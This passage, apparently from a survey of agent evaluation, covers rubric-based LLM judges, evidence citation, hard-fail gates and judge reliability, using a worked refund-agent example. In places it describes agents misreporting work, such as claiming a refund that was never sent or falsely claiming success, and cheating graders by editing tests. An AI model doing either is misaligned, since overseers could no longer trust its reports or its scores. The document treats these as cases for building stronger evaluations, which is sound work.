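The judge should fill in both citations before deciding. EVIDENT enforces this order by having its judge first list what is visible in the screenshots. At that stage, the judge may not compare the list with the agent's answer or decide whether the agent succeeded.

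*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar comparison on simulated phone calls to customer-service agents. Its LLM judges must cite the number of a message or tool event for each judgement, and a program rejects any response that cites one that doesn't exist. The researchers wrote pairs of calls that differed in one behaviour. The verdict on whether the agent's claims were grounded changed from "met" to "not met" when the agent claimed a success that the tools hadn't reported. It didn't change when a tool failed and the agent said so. This is encouraging, but it comes from a few hand-made calls, and the researchers haven't compared the judges with human graders.

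### RULERS: locked rubrics and checked quotations

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, the most complete system of this kind. RULERS requires an LLM judge to score written text against a fixed checklist and support its decisions with quotations. It works in four steps.

An LLM converts the human rubric into a checklist of 20 items, with anchors and rules about evidence. To lock the checklist, the software stores a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone edits them. The judge uses the same checklist for every text, which keeps the interpretation consistent but not necessarily correct, because a vague rubric can produce a vague checklist. Repeating the conversion can also give a different checklist. In three conversions of a rubric for summaries, the number of items that required a quoted sentence varied widely around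 an average of 12.

**Requiring typed evidence.** The judge scores each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present. The evidence it must give depends on the item:

- For a specific point, such as whether an essay states a position, it quotes a sentence.
- For the development of an argument, it quotes from a paragraph.
- For a quality of the whole text, such as its flow, it writes a short assessment and adds supporting quotations.
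- For a quality that no quotation can settle, it lowers its confidence or asks for human review.

**Checking the citations.** A program confirms that each quotation appears in the sentence or paragraph that the judge cited.

The software calibrates the judge's scores with a regression fitted to 200 texts that people have already scored. The regression converts the scores to the human scale and adjusts them so that high and low scores are about as common as they are among human graders. In one example, an essay received 4, 4, 3 and 3 on four traits and a final score of 4, which matched the human grade.

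Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with direct scoring, in which the judge reads the rubric and returns one number, and with three methods that divide the work into parts. The weighted kappa between GPT-4o and human graders was:

| Material | Direct scoring | Best of the three other methods | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
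| Essays by learners of English | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Text generated from structured data | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The main exceptions came from two Llama models grading summaries. CheckEval, a checklist method that doesn't require quotations, reached 0.26 with the smaller model and 0.46 with the larger, compared with 0.21 and 0.45 for RULERS.

Only RULERS used human-scored examples in these comparisons, so Hong and colleagues also tested the other methods with the same calibration, on GPT-4o mini. On the argumentative essays, calibration raised direct scoring from 0.46 to 0.54, about a third of the way to the 0.71 that RULERS reached. On summaries, calibration brought CheckEval to 0.39, nearly level with RULERS at 0.40. When only 50 scored summaries were available for calibration, direct scoring reached 0.36 and RULERS 0.28.

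The comparison may still favour RULERS, because the calibration used only the final score for the other methods but several signals for RULERS. In the worked example, one of these signals was essay length. If human graders tend to give longer essays higher marks, some of the remaining advantage could come from length rather than from better evidence.

Hong and colleagues also removed parts of RULERS one at a time. On the argumentative essays, agreement fell from 0.71 to 0.68 without locking, to 0.68 without the evidence rules and to 0.66 without the final adjustment to the human distribution. Removing the evidence rules lowered agreement on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.05, but three of the four drops were smaller than the standard error of the reduced version's score.

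Requiring quotations therefore seems to have improved accuracy only slightly. It also lets a person see what a score rests on without rereading the whole text. But it takes more computation. RULERS used about 4,800 tokens per argumentative essay, more than three times as many as direct scoring.

Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on written texts, not agent runs. A judge can grade an essay mostly from its text, but can't tell from an agent's message alone whether the payment it describes was made. Given only the refund agent's closing message, RULERS could confirm that the words "I've refunded $86.40" appear in it without detecting that the agent had sent nothing.

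### Why a genuine quotation may not support the score

Requiring citations prevents some errors. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and made the judge cite one for each complaint, the average number of false complaints fell only from 3.36 to 2.88. Mishra and colleagues note that their check rules out invented citations but not misreadings.

The worked example from RULERS contains a citation of this kind. The judge gave an essay a 1 for grammar, spelling and mechanics, and cited the misspelled phrase "oppurtunity of a lifetime". The program accepted the citation because the phrase is in the essay. But the score depends on how many errors the essay has, so one misspelling can't show whether it deserves a 1 rather than a 0 or a 2.

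The same can happen with the refund agent in several ways:

- The judge cites a real payment of $86.40 that belongs to another order.
- The judge passes "no needless questions" after quoting one useful question, although the criterion concerns every question.
- The agent writes "I've sent your refund" after sending $80.00. The message matches the payment record, but the customer will expect $86.40.

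A program can catch the wrong order by comparing order numbers. The criterion about questions needs a complete list rather than an example, so its procedure starts by listing every question. The vague message reveals a gap in the criterion, which the team can close by requiring the agent to state the amount.

For criteria with several levels, the evidence also has to rule out the neighbouring scores. RULERS has the judge explain why each trait didn't score one level higher or lower. For a refund that earns a 1, the judge would cite the payment, the item's price and the tax, which together show that the amount was wrong and that the tax alone explains the difference.

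A team can check whether the evidence a judge cites supports the score by giving a second judge only the criterion, its anchors and that evidence. If the second judge can't reach the same score, the evidence probably doesn't support it.

### What the judge should be able to open

A judge that sees only the transcript can't cite a spreadsheet formula. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers with different access to an agent's work. Its dataset, BankerVerifierBench, covers 24 tasks like those junior investment bankers do, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. It has one agent run per task and 2,464 criteria in total. Two bankers judged every criterion by opening the agent's files. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria (kappa 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the differences.

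The researchers tested four verifiers:

- AutoRubric, the framework by Rao and Callison-Burch, reads only the transcript, including the tool results.
- Archipelago reads text extracted from the files that the agent changed.
- Agent-as-a-Judge opens files by following a fixed series of steps.
- Gandalf is itself an agent. It works on a copy of the files in the original environment, where it can open them in their own formats, run code and choose what to check.

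Dücker and colleagues built Gandalf as well as the dataset. They also tested the verifiers on 396 criteria from 24 personal tasks, such as managing a calendar and sending messages. With all four verifiers running on Gemini 3 Flash, the results were:

| Verifier | Errors, banking | Cost, banking | Errors, personal tasks | Cost, personal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 9.2% | $9.81 | 5.3% | $7.68 |
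| Archipelago | 10.3% | $46.73 | 21.8% | $1.53 |
| AutoRubric | 11.1% | $80.92 | 7.6% | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | $53.25 | 19.8% | $12.12 |

Costs are for grading all 24 tasks once. The main measure is F1 on unmet criteria, which combines the share of unmet criteria that a verifier catches with the share of its "unmet" verdicts that are correct. On the banking tasks, Gandalf scored 0.864 and Archipelago 0.852, too close to tell which is better. The gap was clearer when both ran on GPT-5.4 mini, where Gandalf scored 0.883 and Archipelago 0.742.

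On the personal tasks, the transcript-only verifier came a close second to Gandalf, with an F1 of 0.934 against 0.955, at about a fifth of the cost. Extracted text did much worse on these tasks. Dücker and colleagues think this is because many of the criteria concern what the agent's tools did. A tool result can show that the agent sent a message, but text extracted from files may not.

The refund agent also acts through tools, so a transcript with complete tool results may be enough for most of its criteria. The judge would still need the payment record to catch a refund that the tool reported but the payment system never made.

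Scoring from the transcript alone is less reliable when a criterion depends on the finished product. On the banking tasks, AutoRubric, which sees only the transcript, made errors on 17.0% of criteria about visual presentation but 5.9% of those about specific figures. Gandalf, which opens the files, still made errors on 16.1% of the presentation criteria, and all four verifiers had difficulty tracing values from one file to another.

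Gandalf's lower cost on the banking tasks comes more from grouping criteria than from its use of evidence. AutoRubric sends the whole transcript again for every criterion, which cost $189 for a single task with GPT-5.4. Gandalf grades about half of a task's criteria in one session. Limiting it to four criteria per session raised its cost from about $10 to $72 but barely changed F1, from 0.862 to 0.870.

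If a verdict is missing or unreadable, Gandalf leaves it empty and grades only that criterion again, so a technical fault doesn't count against the agent.

Gandalf's lead warrants caution because its design came from an analysis of an earlier version of the same banking rubrics, it received written guidance about banking conventions that the other three didn't, and the second dataset is private. But the guidance made no measurable difference to F1, and Gandalf did well on the personal tasks without guidance.

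Another team developed RewardKit, a verifier with a similar design. In the researchers' comparison on the banking tasks, its F1 was within about 0.01 of Gandalf's with each of four models, and it cost 24–44% less. This suggests that the approach works beyond one product, but it doesn't show which part of the approach is responsible, because the verifiers differ in their prompts and methods as well as in what they can open.

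## Hard-fail conditions and the final score

Once a judge has scored every criterion, the team has to combine the scores into one result. The refund rubric uses a weighted average, the points earned divided by the points available. If it scores each criterion from 0 to 2, the highest possible total is 24. Suppose the shop has also added a middle level to "no needless questions", so that a single needless question scores 1. Here are two invented runs:

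| Criterion | Weight | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checked before account action | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Eligibility decided from policy and order record | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct refund amount | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Truthful closing message | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| No needless questions | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | 20 | 20 |
| **Final score** | | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Runs B and C get the same score because a weighted average is compensatory, meaning that points earned on one criterion make up for points lost on another. In run C, the agent left the sales tax out of the refund and asked one needless question. The shop can correct the refund by sending the customer a few dollars. But in run B, the agent refunded a person whose identity it had never verified. The shop may have paid a thief, and the agent's good work on other criteria doesn't make that less likely.

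Letting high scores compensate for low ones is fine for most of the rubric. A shop could reasonably prefer an agent that gets every amount right but occasionally asks a needless question to one that never asks but sometimes gets amounts wrong. Compensation is a problem only when a failure is so serious that no amount of good work would excuse it.

### Why a heavier weight isn't enough

Giving the identity check more weight penalizes failure more heavily, but it also gives much more credit for passing, which most agents do most of the time. If the shop raises the weight from 2 to 10, run B falls to 0.50, but run C rises to 0.90, although the agent's behaviour is the same. An agent that checks identity and then gets everything else wrong scores 0.50, the same as run B.

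A negative score doesn't have this side effect, because it subtracts points when the event happens and adds none when it doesn't. If refunding an unverified person subtracts 12 points, run B scores 8 out of 24, or 0.33, and run C stays at 0.83. But run B still gets credit for its other work. Only a penalty as large as all the available points would always reduce the score to zero.

A cap sets the highest score a run can get after the event. With a cap of 0.60, run B scores 0.60. A run that scored less than 0.60 keeps its score, so the cap affects only runs that were otherwise good. The strictest rule is a zero gate, which sets the score to zero whatever else happened.

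| Rule | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Identity weight raised from 2 to 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Penalty of 12 points | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Cap of 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Zero gate | 0 | 0.83 |

A hard fail can use either a cap or a zero gate. If the shop requires at least 0.80 to pass a run, both fail run B. They differ when the shop averages many runs, because a zero lowers the average more than a capped score does.

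### Rules in use

KWBench, the benchmark of professional tasks whose criteria come from predicted mistakes, uses a zero gate. Each task has five mandatory criteria, five that are good to have and five that describe ideal work:

- If any mandatory criterion fails, the score is 0.
- Otherwise, the score is 0.40 + 0.35 × (share of good-to-have criteria met) + 0.25 × (share of ideal criteria met).

An answer therefore scores either zero or at least 0.40. Maloo justifies the gate with the example of the performance plan for the litigious engineer. If one goal in the plan is open to challenge in court, the engineer's lawyer needs nothing else, so meeting the other four mandatory criteria is worth little.

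Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, use both a zero gate and a cap. Their benchmark has 100 tasks in which an agent must change a large software project it hasn't worked on before. A "gate" is a condition that the project's maintainers wouldn't trade for anything else, such as leaving the existing tests untouched. A "blocker" is a property that the change can't do without. The weights add up to 1, and the score is:

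- 0 if any gate fails
- the weighted sum or the task's cap (0.60, for example), whichever is lower, if a blocker fails
- the weighted sum otherwise

In 3,495 runs by seven models, blockers capped the scores of 274 runs (7.8%) and gates zeroed 80 (2.3%). Without these rules, the top model, Claude Opus 5.5, would have scored 3.7 points higher out of 100 and the runner-up, GPT-6 Astra, 2.9 points higher, but the ranking would have been the same. Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude that the rules lower the strongest models' scores most, because those models have more points to lose. This is only roughly true, since Grok 4.6, which came last, also lost 2.9 points because it broke the rules more often than most. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max, the zeroed runs had earned almost nothing anyway.

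Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeliverBench*, combine negative scores with zero gates. They grade the packages of documents that agents produce over 11 long professional projects, such as refinancing a company. Meeting a requirement earns between 1 and 10 points, and some failures cost between 1 and 10. A fatal gate has a weight of zero, so avoiding the event earns nothing:

- If a fatal gate is triggered, the score is 0.
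- Otherwise, the score is 100 × (points earned − penalties) / (points available), limited to the range from 0 to 100.

A project's final package has about 150 criteria on average, so a 10-point penalty would rarely make it fail. Any problem serious enough that the whole package should fail needs the hard-fail gate.

Two of the 77 final scores were zero, presumably because of a gate. One was Kimi K3's score on the refinancing project, where it had averaged 44 on the individual subtasks. With only 11 projects, a single zero can change the ranking. A score of 11 on that project would have brought Kimi K3 level with Qwen 3.8 Max, which finished one place above it.

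AgentPex, the tool presented in *Willful Disobedience*, needs no stated event. Several LLM judges each score one aspect of the run from 0 to 100, and some of these aspects are critical:

final score = the lowest critical score or the weighted average of all scores, whichever is lower

In one run, an airline agent correctly cancelled a customer's two duplicate bookings. The judge of its messages took off 15 points for four subjective or overly polite remarks. Messages are a critical aspect, so the run's final score was 85.

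If every criterion in the refund rubric except needless questions is treated as critical, this rule gives run B a 0. But it also cuts run C to 0.50, because run C left out the tax and so got half marks for the amount. The rule suits criteria on which even a partial failure should limit the whole run, and the refund amount isn't one of them.

The choice of critical aspects matters more than the formula. AgentPex always treats messages as critical, but puts the order of steps, including whether the agent verified identity before changing an account, in a lower tier. An overly polite remark can therefore limit the score directly, while a skipped identity check may only lower the average. Of the three models tested, only o4-mini skipped a required identity check, seven times in 140 runs. It also had the highest average score, at 62.9, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 62.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 57.6. If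 those seven runs scored near its average, setting them to zero for the skipped check would have lowered that average by about three points and put o4-mini behind GPT-4.1.

At the other extreme, a rubric can make every criterion a gate. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, had former consultants grade business analyses by three agents on five criteria, each from 0 to 3. The reports also had to pass about 15 factual and structural checks per task:

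score = 50 × (share of checks passed) + 50 × (average grade / 3)

In the strict version, the score is 0 if any of the five grades is 0. To be acceptable, an analysis must also average at least 2.5 on the grades and pass at least 80% of the checks. Each agent did 70 tasks:

| Agent | Score without the zero rule | Score with it | Analyses with a grade of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 61.5 | 61.4 | 7 |
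| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 52.6 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.2 | 38.5 | 29 |

The rule doubled the gap between o3 and Claude, from 11.3 points to 22.9. It barely lowered o3's score because o3's seven rejected analyses had already scored 0 on all five criteria. Claude's 29 rejected analyses had about two zeros each, so the rule removed credit that many of them had earned.

One of the five criteria is format, so a badly formatted report scores zero even if its analysis is sound. That may be right for a consulting firm's clients. In the refund rubric, the same rule would give zero both to an agent that asked several needless questions and to one that paid a stranger.

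### Writing a hard fail

A team can test whether an event deserves a hard fail by asking whether anything else in the run could make up for it. If the answer is yes, the event belongs in an ordinary criterion. A hard fail then needs four parts: the event that triggers it, any exceptions, the evidence the judge must cite, and the consequence. The refund agent could have these two:

| Part | Refunding an unverified person | Announcing a refund that no record shows |
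|---|---|---|
| Event | The payment record shows a refund that the agent issued before an identity check succeeded | The agent tells the customer that it has made or submitted a refund, but the payment record at that moment shows none for the order, pending or completed |
| Exceptions | The log shows that a member of staff approved the refund | The refund tool had returned "success", or the agent corrected itself before the run ended |
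| Evidence | The time and result of every identity check, and the time of the refund | The exact sentence, the search of the payment record for that order, and the refund tool's result |
| Consequence | The run scores 0 | The run scores 0 |

The first event is narrower than the identity criterion, which also covers reading out account details or changing the account. If the agent tries to refund an unverified person and the payment system rejects the refund, the run fails the criterion but doesn't trigger the hard fail. Another shop might expand the event to include disclosing an address, because a stranger can misuse an address too.

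The hard fail applies even if the person turns out to be the real customer, because the agent didn't know that when it sent the money and would have sent it to a thief too.

The second hard fail has an exception for a faulty refund tool, so the agent isn't penalized for someone else's mistake, though the false message still fails its own criterion. The hard fail also excludes refunds of the wrong amount, which the ordinary criteria already cover.

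Before choosing a cap for a hard-fail condition, the team should work out what the run would score without one. An agent that announces a refund it never sent, but does everything else right, gets 0 for the amount and 0 for the closing message. It scores 12 out of 24, or 0.50, so a cap of 0.60 wouldn't lower its score, but setting the score to zero would.

### What false alarms cost

A hard fail magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly scores a correct refund amount as 0, a perfect run drops from 1 to 0.75. If it wrongly reports an unverified refund, the same run drops to 0.

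The risk of wrongly failing a clean run grows with the number of hard-fail conditions. Suppose a rubric has eight, and each wrongly triggers in 3% of clean runs. If these errors are independent, the probability that a clean run triggers none of them is 0.97⁸, or about 0.78, so about 22% of clean runs fail. With two conditions, about 6% fail.

Real errors are rarely independent. A garbled log could trigger several hard fails in the same run, so the same number of errors would affect fewer runs. With the same 3% rates, the share of clean runs that fail could range from 3%, if the errors always coincide, to 24%, if they never do.

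False alarms also inflate the count of rare events. Suppose the agent refunds an unverified person in 20 of 1,000 runs and the judge catches all 20. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, the judge also flags about 29 of the 980 clean runs. Most of the flagged runs are false alarms, and the problem looks more than twice as common as it is. A person can find the real cases by reading the roughly 49 flagged runs. Someone should also read a sample of the unflagged runs to check for events the judge missed.

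Programs can check many hard fails more reliably than an LLM judge can. For example, a program can compare two timestamps in a log to check whether identity verification came before the refund. Ninety of the 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks have no LLM-judged criteria, and in the other ten these criteria carry at most a quarter of the weight.

A grading program can still contain a badly written rule, so Vrdoljak and colleagues test each grader on cases where they know the correct score. The author's own solution must score 1, and both the untouched project and a change that only adds a comment must score 0. For 35 tasks, the grader must also accept a different valid solution, and for 30 it must reject a cheat, such as a change that edits the tests.

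For the refund agent, a useful test is a run in which the first identity check fails because of a typing error and the second succeeds before the refund. This run shouldn't trigger the hard fail. A second test, in which the agent checks identity just after the refund, should trigger it. Tests like these find errors only in situations someone thought of. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to audit their graders on real runs but haven't yet reported how often the gates are wrong.

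Maloo offers two arguments that KWBench's gate isn't just noise. First, the answers that passed it had similar average scores whichever model wrote them, from 77% to 84% for the top eight models. This is weak evidence, because a gate that failed answers at random would also leave similar models with similar averages. Second, pass rates varied widely with the type of task, which purely random errors wouldn't cause. This argument is stronger, but a judge that was unfairly strict on some types of task could also cause that variation. We would need human verdicts on the mandatory criteria to know how many of the failures were deserved.

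### What a gate protects

A gate can also work exactly as written and zero a run for something trivial. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, looked for such cases in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that programs grade. They define a gate as any check that forces the score to zero when it fails, and sort gates by what they protect:

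| Type of gate | What it protects | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The work the user asked for | A required value is wrong |
| Process | A rule about the method | The agent's script doesn't run the required simulation program |
| Administrative | The packaging | The file lacks a field that the grader needs in order to read it |

An LLM sorted 1,078 gates by type, taking the majority of three votes for each. The votes were unanimous for 94.1% of the gates, and a second round gave the same type for 96.8%. The sorting is therefore consistent, though the researchers haven't compared it with human labels.

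Their example of an unfair zero is an agent that computes the right values but saves them in "result.csv" when the grader expects "results.csv". Running the grader again gives another zero, because the gate works as written. Sediqin and colleagues mark such a run for an upgrade if it meets four conditions:

1. The decisive failure was administrative.
2. The task hadn't specified the format.
3. The values match the reference answer.
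4. The agent hadn't falsely claimed success.

They examined 97 tasks for each of five agents, and later for three newer ones, and never granted an upgrade. For the first five agents, they report that the values were wrong in every candidate run. So they found no correct work on this benchmark that had failed only because of its packaging. But the tasks are difficult, and most runs fell short of full marks. On easier tasks, a wrong file name might more often be the only fault.

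Sediqin and colleagues also found a few zeros that the grader didn't reproduce when they reran it on the saved output. One or two recorded failures per agent became passes (8 of about 216 for the first five agents). Errors in the other direction were more common, with two to nine recorded passes per agent becoming failures. Rerunning a grader can't reveal a badly designed gate, though, because the gate will give the same wrong result again.

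The three types help a team find gates that should be ordinary criteria. Suppose the shop wants a reason code on every refund. Forgetting the code is an administrative failure, so a small weight is enough. But the types don't show how serious a failure is. The identity check is a rule about the method, since the money can reach the right person without it, yet skipping it deserves a zero more than many wrong values do. Sediqin and colleagues treat any constraint that the task states explicitly as critical. That would cover the identity check, but it would also treat a stated file name as seriously as a stated security rule, so the team still has to judge how much harm each failure does.

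### Thresholds and missing evidence

Gates often affect the result more than weights do. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates released versions of agents rather than single runs. It scores each of 40 capabilities, such as protecting passwords or limiting how long a run can last, from 0 to 3. The weighted total determines which of eight levels, from 0 to 7 stripes, a release could reach. But the release must also meet that level's minimum requirements, so one with a high total can still get a low level.

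Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents, using only their code and documentation. The thresholds for each level, not the weights, determined the results. No release could get more than two stripes, because higher levels require the agent to show its safety behaviour in actual runs. Of the 18 releases that got a definite level, 17 had one stripe and one had two.

In the consulting study, Asthana and colleagues similarly found that no agent's average score moved by more than 1.5 points when they tried different balances between the expert grades and the factual checks. The zero rule changed Claude's average by nearly 12 points. A team might therefore do better to discuss what counts as an unverified refund than to debate whether the refund amount should have a weight of 3 or 4.

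This influence is a reason for caution, because the thresholds can be arbitrary. Naik and colleagues set theirs by their own judgement and haven't calibrated them against how well the agents turn out to work. The levels also depended on which evidence the judges saw. When judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. When the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did.

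If the judges can't check a requirement, AgentStripes treats the release's level as undetermined, which is its version of "cannot assess". The report then gives a range, from the level the release would get if it failed the requirement to the level it would get if the judges ignored the requirement. Twelve of the 30 releases had an undetermined level because the judges hadn't seen the necessary files.

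Sediqin and colleagues are stricter. They trust a recorded pass only if it clears four checks: the grader reproduces the result, the agent really computed its answer, its claim of success was true, and the score stayed in the same band over five repeated runs. They usually count a check they can't carry out as failed. Of 84 passes, 34 failed the first check, but for 11 of those they couldn't rerun the grader or couldn't confirm its result offline.

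Only 19 of the 84 passes (23%) cleared all four checks. Excluding the tasks that nobody could regrade raises the figure to 26%. The strict rule makes sense for deciding which results to rely on, since an unconfirmed pass gives little assurance. It is less suitable for hard fails, because a hard fail is a claim that the agent did a particular thing. If the refund agent's log is missing, that is a reason to withhold the pass, but not to report that the agent paid a stranger.

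### What a zero hides

Gates discard information, and the KWBench results can be used to argue for or against using them. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, scored zero on 158 of 219 tasks, yet on those tasks it met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria.

Maloo's case for the gate is that if the mandatory criteria earned proportional credit instead, an answer that analysed the wrong problem could still look like a reasonable first draft. It would score at least 0.53 if it met four of the five mandatory criteria and 60% of the good-to-have criteria. Someone relying on the score might act on the answer, and its polish would make the mistake harder to notice.

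The objection is that this answer gets the same zero as a blank page. If a developer improves the agent so that it makes one mandatory mistake instead of five, its score on the task doesn't change. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose partial credit for a related reason. Four of their seven models earned full credit in only 1–4% of runs, so a pass-or-fail score would have made them look nearly identical. With partial credit, the four scored 32–40%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three.

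The zero is more useful for deciding whether to accept a run, and the partial score for deciding what to fix. A team can keep both by reporting the result of each hard fail beside the score:

| | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|
| Score before hard fails | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hard fail | Refunded an unverified person | None |
| Final score | 0 | 0.83 |

Several of the benchmarks do something similar. Liu and colleagues apply the gates to the final score but not to their breakdown by qualities such as correctness and usability. Sediqin and colleagues leave the recorded score unchanged and put their verdicts next to it. Asthana and colleagues recommend publishing the strict score and keeping both versions, along with the rate of automatic rejections, for internal analysis. But outside readers need both versions too, because someone who saw only the strict scores for o3 and Claude wouldn't know that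 half the gap between them came from the zero rule.

Hard fails should also be reported separately because averaging over many runs can hide a serious failure, even when a gate stops good work from hiding it within a single run. Suppose one version of the refund agent triggers a hard fail in 10% of runs and averages 0.90 in the rest, while another never triggers one and averages 0.81. Both average 0.81 overall. An agent that paid an unverified person in one run out of 20 and was otherwise perfect would average 0.95, well above the shop's pass mark of 0.80. The shop therefore needs a separate limit on hard fails, such as none in the last 500 test runs, however high the average is.

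## How reliably judges apply a clear rubric

Even a rubric with precise criteria, anchors and evidence requirements depends on a judge to apply it correctly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often LLM judges get clear criteria wrong. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 pairs, each with an agent's output and a yes-or-no criterion. The output is a research report in 1,615 pairs and the transcript of a coding run in the other 843. The transcripts average 49,400 tokens, about seven times the length of the reports.

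The criteria came from four existing benchmarks. Peng and colleagues removed any that depended on taste, needed information the judge wouldn't have, combined several independent conditions or duplicated another criterion. For example, they dropped a requirement to use the "most up-to-date" information because nothing specified a date or source. About 6% of the original criteria were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

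After the vague criteria were removed, hired annotators and an internal group separately labelled every pair, following nine written rules. They still disagreed on nearly one pair in ten (90.4% agreement, kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled those disagreements by going back to the evidence.

### Judges compared with people

Peng and colleagues tested 18 models as judges, with one criterion per call. They measured balanced accuracy, averaged over four kinds of criterion. On research reports, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7, and the two human groups averaged 94.5. On coding runs, the best judge, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4, compared with 90.5 for people.

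The comparison favours the humans because any label that both groups chose became the correct answer, so a judge would lose points for correctly labelling an item that both groups got wrong. The human average for coding combines two very different scores, 94.8 for the hired annotators and 86.2 for the internal group, and GPT-5.4 scored between them.

Neither judge was best at both kinds of work, and some kinds of criterion were harder than others:

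| Material | Kind of criterion | Median of 18 judges | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Format and structure | 94 | 95.6 | 95.1 |
| Reports | Dates and numbers | 91 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| Reports | Facts | 89 | 93.8 | 91.0 |
| Reports | Reasoning | 87 | 95.7 | 86.4 |
| Coding | The requested task | 81 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| Coding | Planning and progress | 81 | 83.7 | 92.6 |
| Coding | Tool use | 76 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
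| Coding | System and project rules | 76 | 87.3 | 88.9 |

Most judges struggled most with reasoning in reports and with tools and rules in coding runs. The coding figures are less certain because the agent failed the criterion in only 145 of the 843 pairs. About 90 pairs concern planning, and perhaps 15 of those are failures, so missing one more failure would lower a judge's planning score by about three points.

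These scores probably overstate how well a judge would do with an ordinary rubric. Peng and colleagues removed the vague criteria, so their results don't show how a judge would handle one like "explains the decision clearly". All the labels are also yes or no, so they don't show whether a judge can tell a 1 from a 2 on the refund amount. The agreement that Dong and colleagues found on three-level anchors is better evidence on that question.

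Small error rates add up over a whole rubric, as they do with false alarms on hard fails. If a judge gets 90% of verdicts right and its errors are independent, it grades all five refund criteria correctly in about 59% of runs.

### Accepting too little and demanding too much

Peng and colleagues read the judges' wrong verdicts and describe two main errors, though they don't report how common each one is.

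Partial satisfaction means that the judge passes a response that meets only part of a criterion. For example, one criterion required a table row to include a study's title, its F-test (a statistical test) and its treatment of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the study period and the main conclusion instead.

Requirement expansion is when a judge adds a requirement that isn't in the criterion. One report met a criterion by describing GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, but Claude Opus 4.7, acting as the judge, failed the report on that criterion because it didn't explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard. This resembles the unrequested criteria that Rosset and colleagues found in rubrics written by an LLM, but it is harder to catch because the added requirement appears only in the judge's explanation of a verdict, not in the rubric.

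Both errors could occur with the refund criterion, which requires every refusal to give the policy rule behind it. Suppose the agent refuses refunds for two items but gives the rule for only one refusal. A judge that passes the run has accepted partial satisfaction. If the agent gives the rule for both and the judge fails it for not apologizing, the judge has added a requirement.

Instructions to the judge can address both problems. The judge prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) tells the judge to give no credit for partly meeting a criterion, and not to fail a criterion because another part of the task is weak. It also states that words such as "exactly", "at least" and "every" aren't interchangeable. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 184 personal-assistant tasks on a simulated desktop. Its judge must ignore any requirement that the criterion doesn't state,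 and must fail a criterion if the agent met it but later undid the work.

A general instruction to be strict is less dependable. On a fifth of RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues compared their default prompt with two variants. The strict one told judges to fail anything implicit, ambiguous or partial, and the flexible one told them to accept equivalent wording. On coding runs, the scores changed by these amounts:

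| Judge, from strongest to weakest | Strict prompt | Flexible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 |

No score on reports changed by more than four points. Strictness helped the weaker judges on coding runs and hurt the stronger ones, perhaps because a judge that is already too strict becomes even stricter. The sample probably contained only about 29 failed coding criteria, so missing one more would lower a judge's score by nearly two points.

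The default coding prompt may have caused some of the original errors. It gave judges no instructions for partial satisfaction, whereas the annotators' rules required every mandatory condition to be met. It also allowed only "success" and "fail", with no verdict for a rule that never applied. GPT-5.4 often marked coding runs as failed because of optional or untriggered conditions, and a "not applicable" verdict might have prevented some of those errors.

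The team should therefore give the judge the same rules as the human graders, and add detail to the criteria that judges misapply. The refusal criterion could continue: "If the agent refuses several requests, each refusal needs its own reason. An apology isn't required." Peng and colleagues didn't test additions like these, but they target the specific error without making the judge stricter about everything else.

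### Judging progress and explaining failures

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on agents that operate a computer. It divided 305 long tasks into 2,814 subgoals. For each step of a run, human annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The scores below compare the strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a second human annotator, using macro-F1, which gives "yes" and "no" labels equal importance.

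| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Did this step complete it? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Did this step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
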